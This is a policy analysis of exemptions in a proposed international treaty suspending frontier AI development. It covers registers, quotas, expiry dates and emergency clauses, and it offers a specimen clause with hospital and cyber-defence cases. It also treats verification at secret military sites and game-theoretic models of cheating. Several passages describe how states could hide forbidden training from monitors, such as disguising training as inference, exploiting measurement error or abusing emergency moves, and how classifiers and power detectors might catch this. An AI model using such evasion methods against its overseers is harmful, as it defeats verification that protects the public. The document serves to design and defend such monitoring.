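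Drafters can also restrict the design of the equipment. At a state's main permitted facility, the Chemical Weapons Convention bans reaction vessels larger than 100 litres and production lines set up for continuous operation. For AI, Scher and colleagues note that training with 2025 methods needs much faster links between chips than inference does, so slow cables could leave a cluster able to run models but not train them. However, a very large model may need fast links just to run, and someone may find a way to train over slow ones.

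An exemption can bar AI researchers from working on the exempt system, which makes it harder for a laboratory to continue its suspended work inside a defence ministry. Such a rule could be practical because it would cover relatively few people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development. Their draft proposes tracking the employment of people who used to do restricted research and placing American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organisations.

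Separation deprives the operator of the people who understand the model best, including those most likely to notice a dangerous fault. It also fails if the exempt model does AI research itself, so the rule should bar the operator from passing the model's output to AI developers.

### Registers and equal quotas

A register requires each holder to describe its exempt systems before a dispute begins, so a government can't wait until someone discovers a cluster and then claim the cluster was always exempt. If the register is public, journalists and other states can notice errors, but an attacker could also learn which model protects a power grid and where its chips are.

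The State Department's *START Treaty*, the text of a 1991 agreement on long-range nuclear weapons, let each side publish the basic weapons data but barred it from releasing the other's coordinates and site diagrams without agreement. An AI register could likewise publish each state's number of exempt chips and categories of use, but show the locations and technical details only to the parties' inspectors.

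A register can be out of date whether it is confidential or public. With the draft's 90-day updates, it could be accurate on two successive update dates and still omit a forbidden run between them, since the 10,000-chip cluster would need little more than a day to complete one. The register therefore needs advance notice of changes as well as regular updates.

Equal quotas stop either side from turning its exemptions into a much larger reserve of computing than the other's. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits every state, whatever its size, to one tonne of the most tightly controlled chemicals for permitted purposes. An equal limit is simple and looks fair, which helps governments accept it. But a state with more hospitals or more exposed networks may find it too low, while another gets computing it does not need.

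A quota can also become a target, especially if a ministry fears losing any share it leaves unused. The convention guards against this by requiring states to justify the amounts they hold even below the one-tonne limit. An AI quota should likewise be a ceiling, and states should still have to show why they need each system under it. Even then, two sides with equal numbers of chips would not have equal capability if one had better models.

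### Expiry dates and substitutes

An expiry date stops a temporary exemption from becoming permanent through neglect. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds that fixed time limits for whole agreements are easy to verify and well supported by precedent. Finke also warns that developers could use the last months to prepare for a restart, and that the renewal decision gives outside interests an obvious moment to lobby.

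A ministry that wants to keep its system after an exemption expires might let the fallback decay, then argue that switching off has become too dangerous. To renew the exemption, the holder should therefore have to prove its need again and show that it has tested the fallback. The exemption should end unless renewal is approved. The 1976 treaty, by contrast, renewed automatically every five years unless a party gave six months' notice. Automatic renewal suits a prohibition because inaction keeps the limit in place, but it would also let an exemption continue without review.

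Expiry dates create uncertainty for honest users. A hospital, for example, can hardly plan staffing around a permission that may end next year. A fixed wind-down period would help. An expiry date can still fail as a limit if the approving body renews every permission to avoid disruption, or if a government moves the deadline for everyone, as the Pentagon did in 2026.

A duty to develop a substitute between renewals prevents the holder of an exemption from relying indefinitely on the lack of an alternative, a concern that also shaped the criteria for methyl bromide. But the holder has to pay for two systems for a time. It also controls most of the evidence, so it can run a half-hearted trial and report that the substitute failed.

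Finding substitutes raises a problem for AI that it did not raise for pesticides. An obvious substitute for a large model is a smaller one that performs equally well, but working out how to build it could reveal more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, and the draft restricts that research. The duty should therefore direct the holder towards specialised models, conventional software or more staff.

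### Emergencies

Under Article V(6) of the draft by Scher and colleagues, a party must give the Technical Body at least 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and wait for its approval. In an emergency, a party may move chips for safety or security reasons without notice or approval, but must report the move "as soon as practicable". The Body then verifies that the move took place as reported. The article does not define an emergency, limit how many chips may move or require their return, but the ban on large training runs still applies.

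Notice after the fact is reasonable when a data centre is flooding, but it could easily become routine. Suppose a state moves 500 H100s to a defence site after a cyberattack and reports the move 24 days later. In that time the chips could have completed a run of 10^24 FLOP while inspectors did not know where they were. If nobody objects, the state may do the same after each later attack. Four such moves would leave 2,000 extra chips at the site without approval, even though the state had reported every move.

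Older treaties set tighter limits on urgent or temporary movements. The Chemical Weapons Convention normally requires 30 days' notice before a transfer of its most tightly controlled chemicals. For medical or diagnostic shipments of up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, states need only give notice by the time of the transfer. The exception is too narrow for a state to move a militarily useful amount under it.

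Under the State Department's text of START, each temporary relocation of mobile missiles had to end within 25 days. No more than 15 per cent of road-mobile launchers, or five if that was greater, could be away from their bases for this purpose at once. In a wider emergency dispersal, a party could suspend many of its notifications, but it still had to announce missile launches. An AI emergency clause could similarly let parties move chips at short notice but always require notice of training.

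A time limit would require the chips to go back after, say, 30 days unless the parties approved a longer stay. The draft already treats the Director-General's emergency changes to thresholds this way. The limit would not prevent misuse during those days, so prompt notice matters too. A state under attack might refuse to return the chips, but the other side could point to a missed date instead of arguing over what was "practicable".

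### A specimen clause

The illustrative clause below uses invented numbers to show how the limits fit together. Negotiators would have to set their own.

1. The holder may run the exempt system only for the uses listed in the annex. It may not use the system for AI research or to write training data, or give its output to anyone developing general-purpose AI.
2. The holder may run only the model whose fingerprint appears in the register, on no more than the registered number of chips. It may add documents to the model's input but may not change the weights.
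3. The approving body may permit a change to the weights if tests show that the listed service is failing. All changes to the model and its copies during the suspension count as one training run, which may not exceed 10^23 FLOP.
4. Nobody may work on the exempt system while developing general-purpose AI, or for 12 months before or after doing so.
5. Each party publishes its total number of exempt chips and their categories of use. Inspectors receive the locations and technical details in confidence.
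6. Each party's defence exemptions may not exceed 5,000 H100-equivalents in total. This ceiling does not entitle any system to an exemption.
7. The exemption ends after 12 months unless the holder proves its need again and reports its tests of substitutes. If the approving body refuses renewal, the holder has 60 days to switch to the fallback.
8. In an emergency, a party may move chips equal to 10 per cent of its defence ceiling to an exempt site without approval. It must notify the other parties within 24 hours and return the chips within 30 days unless they approve a longer stay. This paragraph permits no change to any model's weights.

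Paragraph 8 sets the limit at 24 hours because 500 H100s could perform about 4 × 10^22 FLOP of training in one day, less than half the post-training limit.

### Applying the clause to a hospital tool

Suppose a suspension stricter than the 2025 draft also stops general-purpose models already in use. A group of hospitals asks to keep a tool that flags likely strokes on brain scans. The tool uses a small frozen model derived from a general-purpose one and runs on eight H100s.

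The clause fits this case well. The hospitals can describe the use in a sentence, register one fingerprint and keep their existing staff. Their chips would need about four years to perform 10^24 FLOP, and the draft would leave a cluster of that size unmonitored anyway. This exemption would leave little spare capability.

The model could still become less accurate if the hospitals changed scanners. They could first try adjusting the new images to resemble the old ones, then submit test results and ask for a change to the weights under paragraph 3. The US Food and Drug Administration already lets makers of medical AI describe planned modifications in a "predetermined change control plan". Afdideh and colleagues cite audits that found technical details missing from companies' submissions, so the approving body should specify which tests it needs.

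Annual renewal might be the heaviest burden on small hospitals. The tool's supplier could file one application for all of them, and the parties could reasonably allow a longer term for a system this small.

### Applying it to a cyber-defence cluster

Suppose a defence ministry wants to run a frontier model on 2,000 H100s to find and patch flaws in named government networks, and to retrain the model every month using 5 × 10^22 FLOP each time. The cluster could complete each update in about seven hours. Each update is within the post-training limit, but two updates would use up the allowance in paragraph 3 for the whole suspension.

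The approving body can compare the amount of computing requested with the amount the purpose requires. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so a monthly update of that size could train a model with 100 billion weights on about 83 billion tokens. A month's new attack reports would probably make up only a small fraction of those tokens. Spreading the allowance over 60 months would allow 2.8 billion tokens a month, which might be enough. The ministry could reply that it wants the model to practise finding flaws, which takes more computing than training on reports.

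Even a small update is hard to limit to defensive use. Attackers outside the agreement will keep changing their methods, and some will have improving tools. A frozen model's training doesn't cover software written since, and the model may miss a new kind of attack. The ministry can give it current code and reports as input, but this helps less if the model lacks the skill to use them. Retraining could add that skill, but it would also make the model better at finding flaws in a rival's networks, and other parties can't tell from the amount of computing which use the owner intends.

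Allowing retraining would let each side improve models it could use to attack the other. If the sides ban retraining, their defences may weaken month by month, and each may be tempted to retrain in secret or leave the agreement. The cap in paragraph 3 reduces the risk of allowing retraining but does not remove it, because a small, well-chosen set of examples can change a model considerably.

A cautious approving body could start by allowing the frozen model, with current reports as input, alongside up-to-date conventional security tools. It could test the system against recent attacks every three months and permit one retraining if performance fell below a level agreed in advance. Before that retraining, reviewers from both sides would examine the code and data, as the draft requires for monitored training runs.

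The ministry might refuse even that, because a rival could learn from the data which attacks the ministry had detected and which flaws it had not yet fixed. Better wording alone is unlikely to resolve this, so before signing, negotiators should decide whether to allow any retraining for cyber defence.

### Warning signs in an exemption's record

A single renewal may reveal little, but several years of applications can show whether an exemption is still doing its original job. Four patterns deserve questions, although each can have an innocent explanation:

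- *Rising quotas.* The holder asks for more chips while the number of patients or protected networks stays the same. A real increase in attacks could explain this, but the holder should be able to document it.
- *Renewals without work on substitutes.* Applications repeat the previous year's reasons and report no new trials, spending or staff training. Some substitutes take years to build, so the approving body should look for progress rather than completion.
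- *Widening categories.* "Stroke detection" becomes "clinical support" and then "health administration". Each step may seem small, so reviewers should compare the latest wording with the first approval as well as with last year's.
- *Emergency moves in ordinary times.* A ministry reports emergencies when no known attack or disaster has occurred, or returns chips on day 30 and moves them again the next week. Some attacks are secret, but a regular pattern suggests that the ministry is using the emergency route to avoid the normal one.

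The approving body will miss these patterns if new register entries replace old ones. It should keep every earlier version, along with refused requests and the reasons for each emergency move.

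## Checking exempt facilities without exposing secrets

A cap on chips or a ban on retraining reassures a rival only if the rival can check that the exemption holder obeys it. A hospital can make this fairly easy by showing inspectors its chips, its model and some anonymised scans. A defence ministry has good reasons to refuse the same access. The location and size of its cluster would help an enemy pick targets, its software might show how the air defences work, and the questions its analysts ask the model would reveal whom they are watching. But the ministry probably also has more chips and a stronger model than the hospital, so the sites that most need checking are often the hardest to inspect.

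How much an owner has to show depends on what the other side wants to know. An inspector might ask three questions about an exempt site:

1. Are there AI chips that the owner has not declared?
2. Is a declared cluster training a model or only running one?
3. What is the running model used for?

Each question is harder to answer than the one before. Inspectors can count chips, and training usually leaves traces in a cluster's power use and network traffic. The purpose of a running model may leave no outward trace. For example, a model can draw the same power whether it is looking for flaws in its owner's network or a rival's.

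### Lighter checks under Article VII(5)

The draft by Scher and colleagues requires every party to accept continuous on-site checks of how its declared clusters use their chips. Article VII lists possible means, including resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and reruns of declared work. Paragraph 5 lets the Technical Body vary the checks based on how likely a site is to do AI work and how sensitive it is for national security. A sensitive site might have more automated checks, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security rules for those who do enter.

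This paragraph changes the method of checking but not the standard of proof. Under paragraph 3, if the Technical Body decides that the available methods cannot give enough assurance, the owner must power the chips off, and someone must keep verifying that they are off. The draft makes no exception for sensitive sites. Read literally, it could require a state to switch off an air-defence cluster because inspectors could not see enough of it.

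In practice the United States or China could veto such a decision about its own cluster, but other parties could not. A defence ministry will probably ask for the opposite default, under which an exempt cluster keeps running during the dispute. A negotiator who agrees to that should expect much less from the inspections, because the cluster's owner would lose little by making them fail.

Scher and colleagues give two reasons for treating sites differently. Data centres that used to train frontier models could contribute most to forbidden training, so they may need closer monitoring. Lighter checks at military sites would also make the agreement easier for governments to accept. But the draft's commentary warns that unequal checks could damage the agreement if parties see them as unfair. A country with most of its chips in commercial data centres would open nearly all of them to foreigners,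 while a rival that kept more chips under its defence ministry would open fewer. The draft sets no criteria for "sensitivity" and no limit on how many chips may receive the lighter treatment.

Drafters could reduce the unfairness by giving each side the same maximum number of chips under lighter checks and the same list of permitted methods. A facility's owner could also accept tighter technical limits, such as slower links between its chips, in return for fewer visits.

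### What each method shows and what it exposes

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews dozens of possible verification methods and estimates how long each would take to develop. The table gives the estimates for the methods most relevant to an exempt site.

| Method | What it can show | What the owner reveals | Development time |
|---|---|---|---|
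| Counting chips by serial number | Whether the declared chips are present | Their number, type and location | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of gates | Whether chips enter or leave | Movements of goods | Under 2 years |
| Limits on links between groups of chips | That the groups cannot easily train one model together | Cabling and network equipment | Under 1 year |
| Power and network readings compared with a known baseline | Whether the chips are doing approved work | The readings, and the code while inspectors record the baseline | Under 2 years |
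| Rerunning samples of declared work | Whether the work took place as declared | Code, weights and data, inside a jointly secured facility | 1 to 5 years |
| Classifiers that read inputs and outputs | Whether the model is doing forbidden work | Every input and output, to a program | 1 to 2 years, and 1 to 4 to verify that they are running |

Scher and Thiergart are hopeful partly because greater access can often make up for immature technology. If no sensor can yet detect what a cluster is doing, inspectors can go in and read the code. This largely fails at a defence site, because the owner wants to limit access. An exempt site therefore depends more than a commercial one on the methods that are least ready.

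### Looking for undeclared chips

The draft's register lists the type, quantity, location and, where available, serial numbers of the chips in each large cluster, so inspectors can compare the list with what they find. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Cameras and seals can cover the time between visits. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a rack, and a camera can film the racks without showing any screens. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote.

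None of this requires inspectors to know what the chips are computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends rules from nuclear inspections that would protect the host further. Host-country staff would accompany the inspectors at all times. Inspectors would read the monitoring equipment on site instead of receiving its data abroad, and the host could open a random sample of devices to look for hidden functions.

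A video walkthrough, in which a remote auditor tells someone on site where to take the camera, would keep foreign inspectors out of the building. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes these walkthroughs as relatively established but relatively invasive. The paper suggests that checks on exported chips could test methods that a broader AI agreement would need.

Confirming that declared chips are present is easier than confirming that there are no others. Inspectors also have to look at rooms that supposedly contain no chips, and at a military base those rooms may hold weapons or codes unrelated to AI. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests using equipment that detects chips and inspecting items that leave rooms not yet searched. Both could shorten the time an inspector spends in a secret room, but someone would still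 need to go in or bring the equipment close.

To find undeclared clusters, parties would rely heavily on their intelligence services. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. An exemption can complicate this search, because a base with a declared cluster has a legitimate reason for the power lines and cooling plant that might otherwise attract attention.

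Whistleblowers and interviews need no new technology, and a large AI project involves many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors listed in OpenAI's paper on its GPT-4 model. They propose that relevant employees regularly visit an office secured by the inspectors, so that nobody can tell which of them reported something. But they warn that a state could restrict a violation to a small group of carefully vetted people. Defence and intelligence sites already employ such people, who may go to prison for discussing their work with foreigners. This makes human sources less reliable at an exempt site than at a company, unless the exemption gives staff a legal right to report breaches.

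### Telling training from inference

The most encouraging tests of 2026 measured power draw. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clipped a current probe to one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software used only the power draw to distinguish between training, inference and non-AI work, with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. Training was recognisable partly because of the step in which the chip updates the weights.

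They then assumed that the chip's operator was trying to disguise training as inference, and made 680 more recordings to test four ways of doing so. An improved detector caught training at least 99 per cent of the time for three of the four strategies, although it had no earlier examples of the strategy being tested. The result is strong for a sensor that reads no code or data, but the experiment covered one chip in a laboratory, and the fourth strategy evaded the detector more often.

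A detector that mislabelled 3 per cent of its readings would produce about 300 wrong labels a day in a cluster of 10,000 chips, if it read each chip once a day. An inspector therefore cannot accuse a government on the basis of a single reading and would need to combine many. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) combined readings from a meter outside the chips to look for training hidden in a declared inference workload. It used a statistical test that lets an inspector keep checking as data arrive without raising the overall risk of a false alarm. The test caught most long hidden training runs within a day.

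A day may be fast enough, because even the whole 10,000-chip cluster would need slightly longer than that to reach the draft's training ban. A warning could therefore come before the run was complete, though it would help only if somebody could act on it. The test covered synchronous training, in which chips exchange results in step, so an agreement could not assume the same performance against other training methods.

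Baker and colleagues describe a more ambitious use of such measurements, called compute accounting. The inspector estimates how much computing the cluster did, subtracts the work the owner declared and verified, and asks the owner to explain the rest. Power readings are hard to convert into a count of operations, because a chip may do useful work at anywhere from under 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of its maximum speed.

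The method therefore has a margin of error, which could hide many chips in a large exempt cluster. Five per cent of 10,000 chips is 500, enough to break the draft's training ban in under a month. Baker and colleagues designed their methods to oversee work that occupies thousands of chips for months, so the methods would suit a suspension with a high training threshold much better than the 2025 draft.

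#### Limiting the links between chips

Scher and Thiergart favour a physical restriction that requires no access to code. The owner divides its cluster into groups of, for example, 128 chips. Chips within a group communicate at full speed, perhaps 400 gigabits a second, but the links between groups carry only about 1 megabit a second. Inspectors confirm the arrangement by looking at the cables and switches and leaving cameras behind.

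Suppose several groups tried to train a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights. In the usual method, the groups repeatedly exchange a correction for every weight. One full exchange, at 16 bits per correction, would take 16 seconds over the fast link and 75 days over the slow one. A group that only runs the model has to send out just the finished text. The slow link can carry about 31,000 tokens a second at 32 bits each, which is roughly what 128 H100s would produce with this model under the earlier inference assumptions.

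Link limits suit some exempt uses poorly. Satellite images, video and radar data are far larger than text, so an intelligence site would need wider links for incoming data than for outgoing answers. Link limits also don't prevent training inside one group. By the earlier formula, 128 H100s could reach the draft's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in about nine days. A group of eight would need about five months, but eight H100s cannot hold the Llama model at 16-bit precision. Link limits can rule out a run on the scale of a new frontier model, but enforcing a threshold as low as the draft's also requires power readings or reruns.

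#### Rerunning declared work

For a rerun, the owner records what its chips did, and a second computer repeats a random part of that work to see whether the results match. Both sides have to trust the second computer. Baker and colleagues suggest a small cluster where the inspectors supply and guard the chips, while the owner guards the building and controls everything that leaves it. The inspectors might learn only whether the work passed the check.

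Such a check could help a sensitive site give its most important assurance, that it is not training a powerful model. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a facility that holds dangerous data and wants to prove that it is analysing the data without training such a model on them. The paper proposes attaching secure devices to the chips and taking measures to stop the data from being moved elsewhere for processing. Outsiders would learn that no such training was taking place, while the details of the facility's work would stay secret.

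*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that would help inspectors detect false records. The device sits where a data centre connects to the outside world and gives inspectors cryptographic fingerprints of all the data that pass through, but not the data themselves. The owner can see everything the device sends to the inspectors. Later, the inspectors choose some fingerprints at random, and the owner must submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one.

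The device is still only a specification, although its designers expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. They designed it with a company in mind that serves a language model to customers over the internet. The device would reveal less about an air-defence centre, because the people who use the results there may work inside the monitored boundary.

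An intelligence agency would also have to store the material it might be asked to produce. Baker and colleagues suggest that owners of classified data keep their own encrypted records, delete them after perhaps a few days, or store only a random sample. They estimate that storage would add around 0.01 per cent or less to the cost of running the model, so the obstacle is secrecy. An agency may still refuse to put its model and its intelligence reports into a building that a rival helps to guard, however strict the rules on what may leave it.

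### Finding out what a running model is used for

An exemption defined by purpose depends on whether the other party can tell what the model is used for. Suppose an agreement allows a cluster to run a general-purpose model for early warning but not for choosing targets. The model may examine the same satellite images for both tasks, and counting the chips and proving that nobody is training would not show the other party which task the analysts requested. The same is true of an exemption for cyber defence, and of a ban on using the exempt model for AI research.

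Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. Their draft largely avoids the harder problem by leaving existing models alone. A suspension that halts existing models but exempts some by purpose would have to verify that the exempt ones are not doing dangerous work.

An agreement could require exempt sites to run classifiers like those that screen requests to Fable 5. In the version that Scher and Thiergart describe, one country writes a classifier and the other runs it on all of the model's inputs and outputs. The classifier outputs only "permitted" or "not permitted". Scher and Thiergart expect it to add less than 10 per cent to the cost of running the model. The classifier need not be very sensitive, because a serious violation would probably take many requests. If it caught only one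 forbidden request in a hundred, it would have a 99 per cent chance of flagging at least one out of 500.

False alarms are a greater difficulty. If an intelligence agency sent its model a million requests a day and the classifier wrongly flagged one in a thousand, someone would have to examine a thousand flagged requests every day, each of which might contain a secret. Scher and Thiergart suggest a multinational committee working on computers with no outside connection, but acknowledge that it may be hard to check flagged requests without leaking anything. They also point out that a classifier could more easily enforce a ban on all cyber-security work than a ban on offensive operations alone. An exemption for cyber defence would require the classifier to distinguish defensive work from offensive work.

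The inspectors must also know that every request reaches the classifier. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that adding AI research to the uses that companies' classifiers look for would be fairly easy, but that proving to outside inspectors that the monitoring covers everything would be much harder. A company can be confident about its own system because it controls it, but a rival government has no control over an exempt military cluster, and the methods that might replace that control still need years of work.

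A model's purpose is much easier to check when the model can do only one thing. If the fingerprint on a hospital's chips matches a small model that can only flag strokes on brain scans, inspectors know what the model is for without reading any patient's data. The same check might work for some defence systems, such as a small model built only to sort radar returns. For a general-purpose model at a secret site, inspectors currently have little way to verify a clause limiting its purpose, so negotiators should accept one only if they could tolerate the other side breaking it.

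### Keeping AI clusters away from military sites

Scher and Thiergart advise against placing AI data centres at sensitive military facilities, because inspections there are more likely to expose unrelated secrets. They also recommend keeping AI chips separate from other computers, since a building's total power use reveals little about the AI chips if other machines also use a lot of electricity. In the draft, Scher and colleagues ask parties to avoid mixing the two, though they concede that the inconvenience may sometimes outweigh the benefit.

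If a defence exemption means lighter inspection for military clusters, owners have a reason to put their clusters inside bases and connect them to classified systems. They may also have honest reasons to do so. A base has guards, and keeping the cluster there means an air-defence network doesn't have to send its data to a distant building over a cable that an enemy could cut. Over time, more of a country's AI chips could end up where inspectors see least, even if nobody intended to cheat.

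Housing the chips in a separate building just outside the base, with its own fence, power supply and a single data link, would be a reasonable compromise. Inspectors could count the chips and measure the power without entering the base. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could monitor the gates of certain former missile plants for up to 13 years. They could weigh departing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, and x-ray some of them, but they could not enter the plants. A similar perimeter check would suit a building full of chips, although inspectors at the gate would not see data leaving by cable.

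Drafters could require exempt clusters above a certain size to be in a separate building outside the base, and allow a smaller cluster inside the base where a delay or a broken cable would endanger lives. The owner should have to explain why the cluster cannot move, and military ownership alone should not be enough.

### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The same conflict arises under the Chemical Weapons Convention, because a party may demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection of any place in another party's territory, including a military base. Part X of the convention's verification annex deals with this through managed access. The inspected state must allow "the greatest degree of access" but may take measures to protect national security. It can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking whether listed chemicals are present.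 It can also let inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them.

A state may give inspectors less than full access, but it must then make every reasonable effort to answer their concern by other means, and it may not use managed access to conceal a breach. This requirement is the part of managed access most useful for an AI agreement. A ministry that refuses to show its code, for example, would have to offer other evidence on the same question, such as a power reading or a supervised rerun.

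The convention is easier to apply to chemicals than to AI, for two reasons. A chemical inspector can let the host log off its computers, but an inspector at an AI site needs to check those computers. The host can also keep inspectors outside the site's perimeter for up to 108 hours after they reach the country. Chemical residues may well survive that long, but a 10,000-chip cluster could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP more than three times over in those hours, and the chips themselves would show no sign of it afterwards. An AI agreement therefore needs meters and cameras that are already recording when a dispute begins.

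The Chemical Weapons Convention's Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection only by a three-quarters majority, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. That rule could not work in a council whose only members are the United States and China, because neither could vote. If both had to approve each inspection, either could block inspections of its own sites.

Governments have little experience with the procedure. Britain tested managed access in practice inspections of its own military sites around 1990, while governments were still negotiating the convention. But by 2025, 28 years after the convention came into force, no party had requested a real challenge inspection. The rules show what governments will accept on paper, but nobody has tested them against a state with something to hide.

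### Naval reactor fuel

Nuclear safeguards include a more direct precedent for a military exemption. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most countries from making nuclear weapons, but not from powering submarines with nuclear reactors. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, therefore lets a state withdraw nuclear material from normal safeguards for a military use that the treaty does not ban.

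The state must tell the IAEA about the activity and promise not to use the material for weapons. The two must then agree on an arrangement that specifies, as far as possible, how long or in what circumstances safeguards will not apply. The state has to keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material, and safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use. The IAEA's agreement covers only matters such as timing, procedures and reporting. The agency cannot approve or reject the military activity or demand classified knowledge of it.

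Canada considered buying nuclear submarines in the late 1980s but dropped the plan in 1989, and no country had used the paragraph when Australia announced in 2021 that it planned to acquire nuclear submarines with American and British help. In March 2023 Australia asked the IAEA to begin negotiating an arrangement. The reactors will contain highly enriched uranium, which is suitable for weapons, but Australia says it will receive them as sealed, welded units that need no refuelling. It has also promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, which matters because the reactor fuel would need further processing before it could be used in a weapon.

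Unlike Australia, Brazil is developing its own submarine reactor and enriches its own uranium, though it plans to use low-enriched fuel. Its safeguards agreement with Argentina, the IAEA and a joint Brazilian-Argentine inspection agency provides for "special procedures" when nuclear material powers a submarine. Brazil opened discussions on those procedures in 2022. Inspectors in Brazil have to consider a whole fuel industry, whereas in Australia they could concentrate on a few sealed reactors.

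The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, has treated both cases as technical negotiations and said he would send the Australian arrangement to the agency's Board of Governors once it was finished. China objects that the submarine deal exploits a gap in the safeguards system and wants all member states to help settle the matter. By late 2025 the agency had not announced a completed arrangement with either country. Nobody had worked out in advance how inspectors would apply paragraph 14, though it had existed for half a century.

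Under an AI clause modelled on paragraph 14, a state would declare the number of exempt chips, the model's fingerprint and the period of the exemption, and promise not to train. Inspectors would check the chips before they entered the military site and after they left. The state would not have to explain its air defences, which should make the clause easier to accept than full inspection.

The arrangement would also give the other side less assurance about an AI cluster than it does about submarines. Inspectors can measure uranium before and after use, and running a reactor changes the composition of its fuel. A chip carries no comparable record of what it computed at a military site, and its owner may have copied any weights it produced. Checking an exempt AI cluster only before and after the exemption is therefore not enough. The arrangement would need at least a sealed power meter that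 runs throughout the exemption, and negotiators should agree before the suspension takes effect on how to install and read it.

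## Judging and answering a suspected abuse

Suppose the sealed power meter at an exempt air-defence cluster starts to show heavy use day and night. The owner may be training a forbidden model, or its forces may be on alert. The rival government has to decide how much the reading should raise its suspicion, and what to do before it knows which explanation is right.

### How much a warning sign proves

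A warning sign is weak evidence of cheating if honest parties often show it too. Suppose, for illustration, that a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival is cheating, and that heavy power use appears in 90 per cent of cheating cases. In 1,000 such situations, 100 rivals would be cheating, and 90 of them would show heavy power use.

If honest parties show heavy power use only 5 per cent of the time, 45 of the 900 honest rivals would show it. Cheats would then account for 90 of the 135 rivals with heavy use, and the chance of cheating would rise to 67 per cent. But an exempt cluster that runs an air-defence model around the clock has a good reason to use a lot of power. If exempt work means that honest parties show heavy use 60 per cent of the time, 540 honest rivals would show it, and the chance of cheating would rise only to 14 per cent.

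Each independent sign multiplies the odds of cheating by the ratio of the two frequencies, which is 18 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. For the probability of cheating to rise from 10 to 90 per cent, the odds must rise from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81.

| Independent signs seen | Chance of cheating if honest parties show each sign 5% of the time | Chance of cheating if they show it 60% of the time |
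|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 67% | 14% |
| 2 | 97% | 20% |
| 5 | Over 99% | 46% |
| 11 | Over 99% | 91% |

An inspector would struggle to find 11 independent signs at one site. Electricity use, heat and cooling water use rise together when chips work harder, so measuring all three adds little to measuring one. The inspector would do better to look for a single sign that honest operators rarely show, such as weights that do not match the registered fingerprint.

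By the earlier rule for when restraint is worthwhile, a government that stands to lose four times what it gains should stop holding back once the chance that its rival is cheating passes 20 per cent. At an exempt site, it would reach that point after two weak signs, but it would need nine more to accuse its rival with 90 per cent confidence. An agreement needs responses that a government can use between these two points.

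### Whether cheating pays

In a prisoner's dilemma played once, each side does better by cheating. If the two governments face the same choice every month, each also has to consider what cheating now would lose it later. Let *T* be what a government gets in a round if it cheats while the other side holds back, *R* what it gets if both hold back, and *P* what it gets if both race, where *T* > *R* > *P*. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government puts on the next round relative to the present one, and let *q* be the chance of catching a cheat in each round.

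Suppose that a government races for ever once it catches its rival, and never accuses an honest one. Cheating once gains *T* − *R*. With probability *q* the cheat then receives *P* instead of *R* in every later round, a loss worth δ(*R* − *P*)/(1 − δ) today. Restraint pays if the gain is no larger than the expected loss:

*T* − *R* ≤ *q*δ(*R* − *P*)/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and solving for δ gives

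δ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / [(*T* − *R*) + *q*(*R* − *P*)]

With the invented payoffs *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, δ must be at least 0.50 if the other side catches every cheat, 0.83 if it has a 20 per cent chance of catching each one, and 0.95 if that chance is 5 per cent. If δ is only the chance that the agreement survives into another round, these thresholds correspond to expected lifetimes of about 2, 6 and 21 rounds.

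One badly monitored exempt site can determine *q* for the whole agreement. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheater will cheat wherever it is least likely to be caught, so the chance of detecting a violation is roughly the chance that the weakest check would detect it. Excellent inspections at fifty commercial data centres do little to deter a government that has a large, poorly monitored cluster on a military base.

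An exemption can also raise *T*, because a cheat that already holds a strong model and many chips has more to gain. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* treats the first defector's advantage as a key test of an agreement's stability. If a tighter cap on exempt chips cut *T* from 5 to 4, the threshold would fall from 0.95 to 0.91 at a 5 per cent chance of detection, and from 0.83 to 0.71 at a 20 per cent chance.

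*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents a more detailed model that includes the time a government has to respond. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats from six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, because much of the follower's earlier progress came from copying the leader. The leader can restart if it discovers the cheating within that time. A 32 per cent chance of discovery is enough to make cheating not worthwhile for the follower, although a follower that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time.

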